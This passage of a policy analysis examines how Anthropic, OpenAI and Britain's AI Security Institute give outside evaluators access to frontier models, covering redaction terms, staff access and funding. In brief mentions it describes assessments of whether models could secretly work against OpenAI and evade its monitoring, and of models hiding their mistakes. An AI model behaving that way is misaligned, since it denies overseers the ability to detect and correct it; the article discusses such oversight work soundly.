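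Anthropic's first choice fits poorly with that last condition. It named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, and said it would pay for the work itself. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. Anthropic defended the arrangement by saying that the work was urgent and that no settled system existed for funding it. This explains why Anthropic would pay, but not why it chose a business partner. Faculty may still do honest and useful work, but a favourable report from it would persuade fewer people than the same report from an evaluator with no such ties.

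On 29 September the leaders of six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The one-page accord includes independent evaluation as one of four safety measures. It is voluntary and does not specify how evaluators should work, so the signatories could meet it in very different ways.

### The argument over publication

Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published. The companies worried that evaluators might take trade secrets to a rival. Measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

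Both companies disputed part of this account. OpenAI said that it did not seek approval of whole reports, only the removal of confidential information, and evaluators could disclose major redactions. Anthropic said that the description did not fit all of its discussions, and evaluators it had already worked with controlled their methods, conclusions and publications. But Anthropic reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators while they learned how its models worked and built a relationship with the company.

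The companies' worry is legitimate, since an embedded evaluator might see the training methods that give a developer its lead. But details of those methods may also be evidence about safety. For example, an evaluator might discover that a new training method makes a model much more capable and also more inclined to hide its mistakes. A full explanation of the danger would describe the method. If the developer removes the description, readers learn that a problem exists but can't judge how serious it is or whether other companies have it too.

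In the same month, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. CNBC (2026) reports that the company said they had violated its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed that and said it remained committed to working with such evaluators.

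The public evidence doesn't show which account is right, and the two could overlap, because an employee who tells an evaluator too much may well break a confidentiality rule. Balesni also wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. If he is right, evaluators have lost employees' candid help, which a contract can't easily restore. An outsider with access to thousands of documents often needs an employee to point out which ones matter.

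### METR's terms at Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced a much more generous agreement. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees got company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR can publish assessments of the company's risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic can ask for redactions only in limited categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of model architecture.

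METR can also describe the kind of material Anthropic removed and say whether it agrees with the removal, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic encourages its employees to speak to the METR team as they would to colleagues working on the same risks. It compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors in the largest banks. The comparison is a little generous, because a bank can't remove its inspectors.

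METR was the only evaluator on these terms. Anthropic sorts outside evaluators into three tiers. Those in the middle tier get less information than METR but, like METR, can publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio is in the lowest tier, which is hard to reconcile with its principle of publishing its own reports, since it may have full control of a report's text and still be unable to release it. Adopting AEF-1 doesn't oblige a developer to offer terms that match the standard.

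A report that METR published in November shows that even a good agreement with a company can keep important findings from the public. METR studied whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, using about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models roughly twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR said that its access to data was unprecedented, but Anthropic's redactions limited how METR could present its more detailed estimates. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR as saying that some of the findings that "most informed our conclusions about risk" were redacted.

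Anthropic says that this project began well before the embedded programme and is separate from it, so it isn't a direct test of the October terms. It is still impressive outside work, because METR published an uncomfortable finding while Anthropic was preparing to go public. Cotra, who was not describing her own project, wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its Responsible Scaling Policy. An outsider with this much evidence can argue publicly that a developer has reached one of its own limits, though Anthropic still decides what to do about it.

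### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce studies AI systems and the methods for overseeing them, and Goodfire specialises in interpreting what happens inside models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of what assessors may receive, depending on the evaluation: snapshots of models taken during training, source code, training data, monitoring systems, documents and conversations with staff.

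The table gives the main terms, as reported in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and in the press. A dash means that these accounts do not give the term.

| Assessor | Subject and access | Length | Staff and interviews | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice. Selected models and snapshots, training data, monitoring records | Four months, with a team of six | Pre-approved employees, and others if OpenAI is involved | Two reports. OpenAI may request redaction of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
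| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Snapshots, records of the model's attempts, monitoring records | — | — | — |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. Selected models, test results, safety documents | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | Pre-approved researchers | No public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
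| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training. "Deep access" to models and systems | — | — | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but Goodfire will also publish what it learns |

Apollo has the most detailed public terms. They include an unusual rule that Apollo can't publish a claim based only on what an OpenAI employee says in conversation. If an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week, for example, Apollo can look for the gap in the monitoring records or ask OpenAI for a formal statement confirming it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but a true remark may never reach the public if no record of the fact exists.

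Goodfire's work looks least like an independent assessment, because its main audience is OpenAI's own staff. thezvi says it resembles contract work. He adds that, according to The Information, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. The work could still make models safer, but it wouldn't give the public much of a check on OpenAI.

In October, METR proposed that alignment assessments survey misalignment broadly and that evaluators ideally have access to code and infrastructure, including the training code, comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. The first phase of its agreement with OpenAI covers a single training run, a scope that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote was "less expansive" than METR's proposal. Within that run, METR sets its own priorities and can keep revising its experiments. But if the first results suggest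 that the worst behaviour began in another run, METR would need a new agreement to investigate that run. METR and OpenAI have preliminarily agreed on a second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but not yet on its scope.

OpenAI's program differs from what Altman had promised. Starting with the largest run is sensible, since new problems are quite likely to appear there, and four credible organisations examining different parts of the company may find more than one organisation with a very broad brief. But Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright,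 reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves the individual members of an assessor's team.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and there is a procedure for confirming what they learn informally. Pre-approval also helps staff know when they are allowed to talk. But thezvi notes that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. METR has explicit permission to examine safety practices at Anthropic, which suggests that a similar review would be possible at OpenAI.

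### Britain's early access

Britain's AI Security Institute is a government body, but like a non-profit it relies on voluntary agreements for access. In September the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models before an American review. The institute said in a letter that month that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to the Mythos 5.1 model.

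Reuters' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026) reports that the administration reversed its position in October. On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. He did not list the other models.

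NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes the institute as the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates such models. Its money and expertise did not protect it from a decision in Washington. Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The episode also suggests that governments may not be able to solve the access problem by taking over from the companies. Most governments have no frontier developer on their territory, so their institutes would need the consent of both the company and the American government.

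### Who pays

METR takes no payment for its assessments and relies on donors. CNBC reports that they committed about $71 million in the six months before August 2026, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. The two figures aren't directly comparable because donors may spread commitments over several years. METR had fewer than 50 full-time staff.

Wijk and colleagues estimate that the Hugging Face investigation used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI, nearly twice what it cost to run all 14 models on the engineering benchmark OWE-Bench. Few independent groups could have paid that much, and most of the analysis depended on AI agents. So even METR, with $71 million in commitments, used OpenAI's computing power to investigate OpenAI. METR could perhaps afford to pay for such work now, but a university group offered the same access would probably have to take the credits.

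Like smaller evaluators, METR can also test models without working with their developers. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its assessments of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as partnerships, but METR tested models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen with no company involvement. An evaluator that can test a developer's models without permission doesn't need to please that developer, but it can't investigate what happens inside the company.

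Vals AI, a company that builds tests of how well models do professional tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. Investors expect a return, so the company will eventually need customers. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked CNBC what happens to an auditor's business after it publishes an unfavourable report. An evaluator that sells to many hospitals and banks could survive losing one AI developer as a client, but one that depends on two or three developers might not.

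Under a proposal that Tech Policy Press published in 2025, leading AI developers would pay for assessments through a pooled fund but would not choose their assessors. Each developer would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or $10 million on spending of $20 billion. An independent non-profit would run the fund, select the assessors and pay them. Assessors would move to another company after a set period.

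If six companies contributed an average of $30 million, the fund would have $180 million, enough to support several organisations of METR's size. But because the formula is based on capital spending, a developer that rents computing power would contribute less than one that builds data centres, even if its model were equally dangerous. A levy on total AI spending would be fairer. Rotation also has a drawback, because an assessor who leaves after a year takes a lot of knowledge away. The Hugging Face investigators were still correcting basic misunderstandings on their third visit.

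Anthropic says that in the long run it would like the money for outside assessors to come from pooled or government sources. Even then, a developer could refuse to admit the assessor a fund chose, so the fund would need companies to agree in advance to accept its choices.

### Wider access for a small group

These arrangements have given outsiders much deeper access than they had a year earlier, but very few people benefit directly. Only six organisations have named roles at Anthropic or OpenAI: METR (at both), Apollo, Transluce, Goodfire, SecureBio and Faculty. None is a university. Anthropic has also contacted Hugging Face, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*.

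Developers have decent reasons to start with a small group of evaluators. Because of the risk of leaks, a developer can reasonably prefer people who have already handled secrets well, and experience matters when an investigation lasts only six weeks. But these criteria favor evaluators who have already been given access. Anthropic lets its most trusted evaluators publish freely and asks new ones to get approval, so newcomers have the least opportunity to show the public that they are independent. An evaluator that gained its experience inside a company will also look better qualified for the next contract than one that never got in.

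A ban on working at two companies at once would worsen the shortage of evaluators and stop them from comparing the companies from the inside. If METR had to choose between OpenAI and Anthropic, the company it left might replace it with a less experienced evaluator or use the shortage as an excuse for having none.

Researchers elsewhere may still benefit from what the embedded evaluators publish. If Apollo explains how to find signs of deception in training records, a university group could try the same method on an open model. If Transluce finds that a common alignment test misses an important kind of behaviour, the people who maintain similar tests can fix them. These benefits depend on publication, so the restrictions on Transluce's results and the uncertainty about METR's terms at OpenAI matter to researchers outside the companies too.

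The embedded evaluators may also strongly influence future rules. OpenAI developed its procedures with input from the assessors and intends to use what it learns to help establish industry best practice. Universities and smaller evaluators will have a weaker claim to shape those rules if only the people the companies chose have relevant experience. They could still comment on the draft terms if the companies published them before signing.
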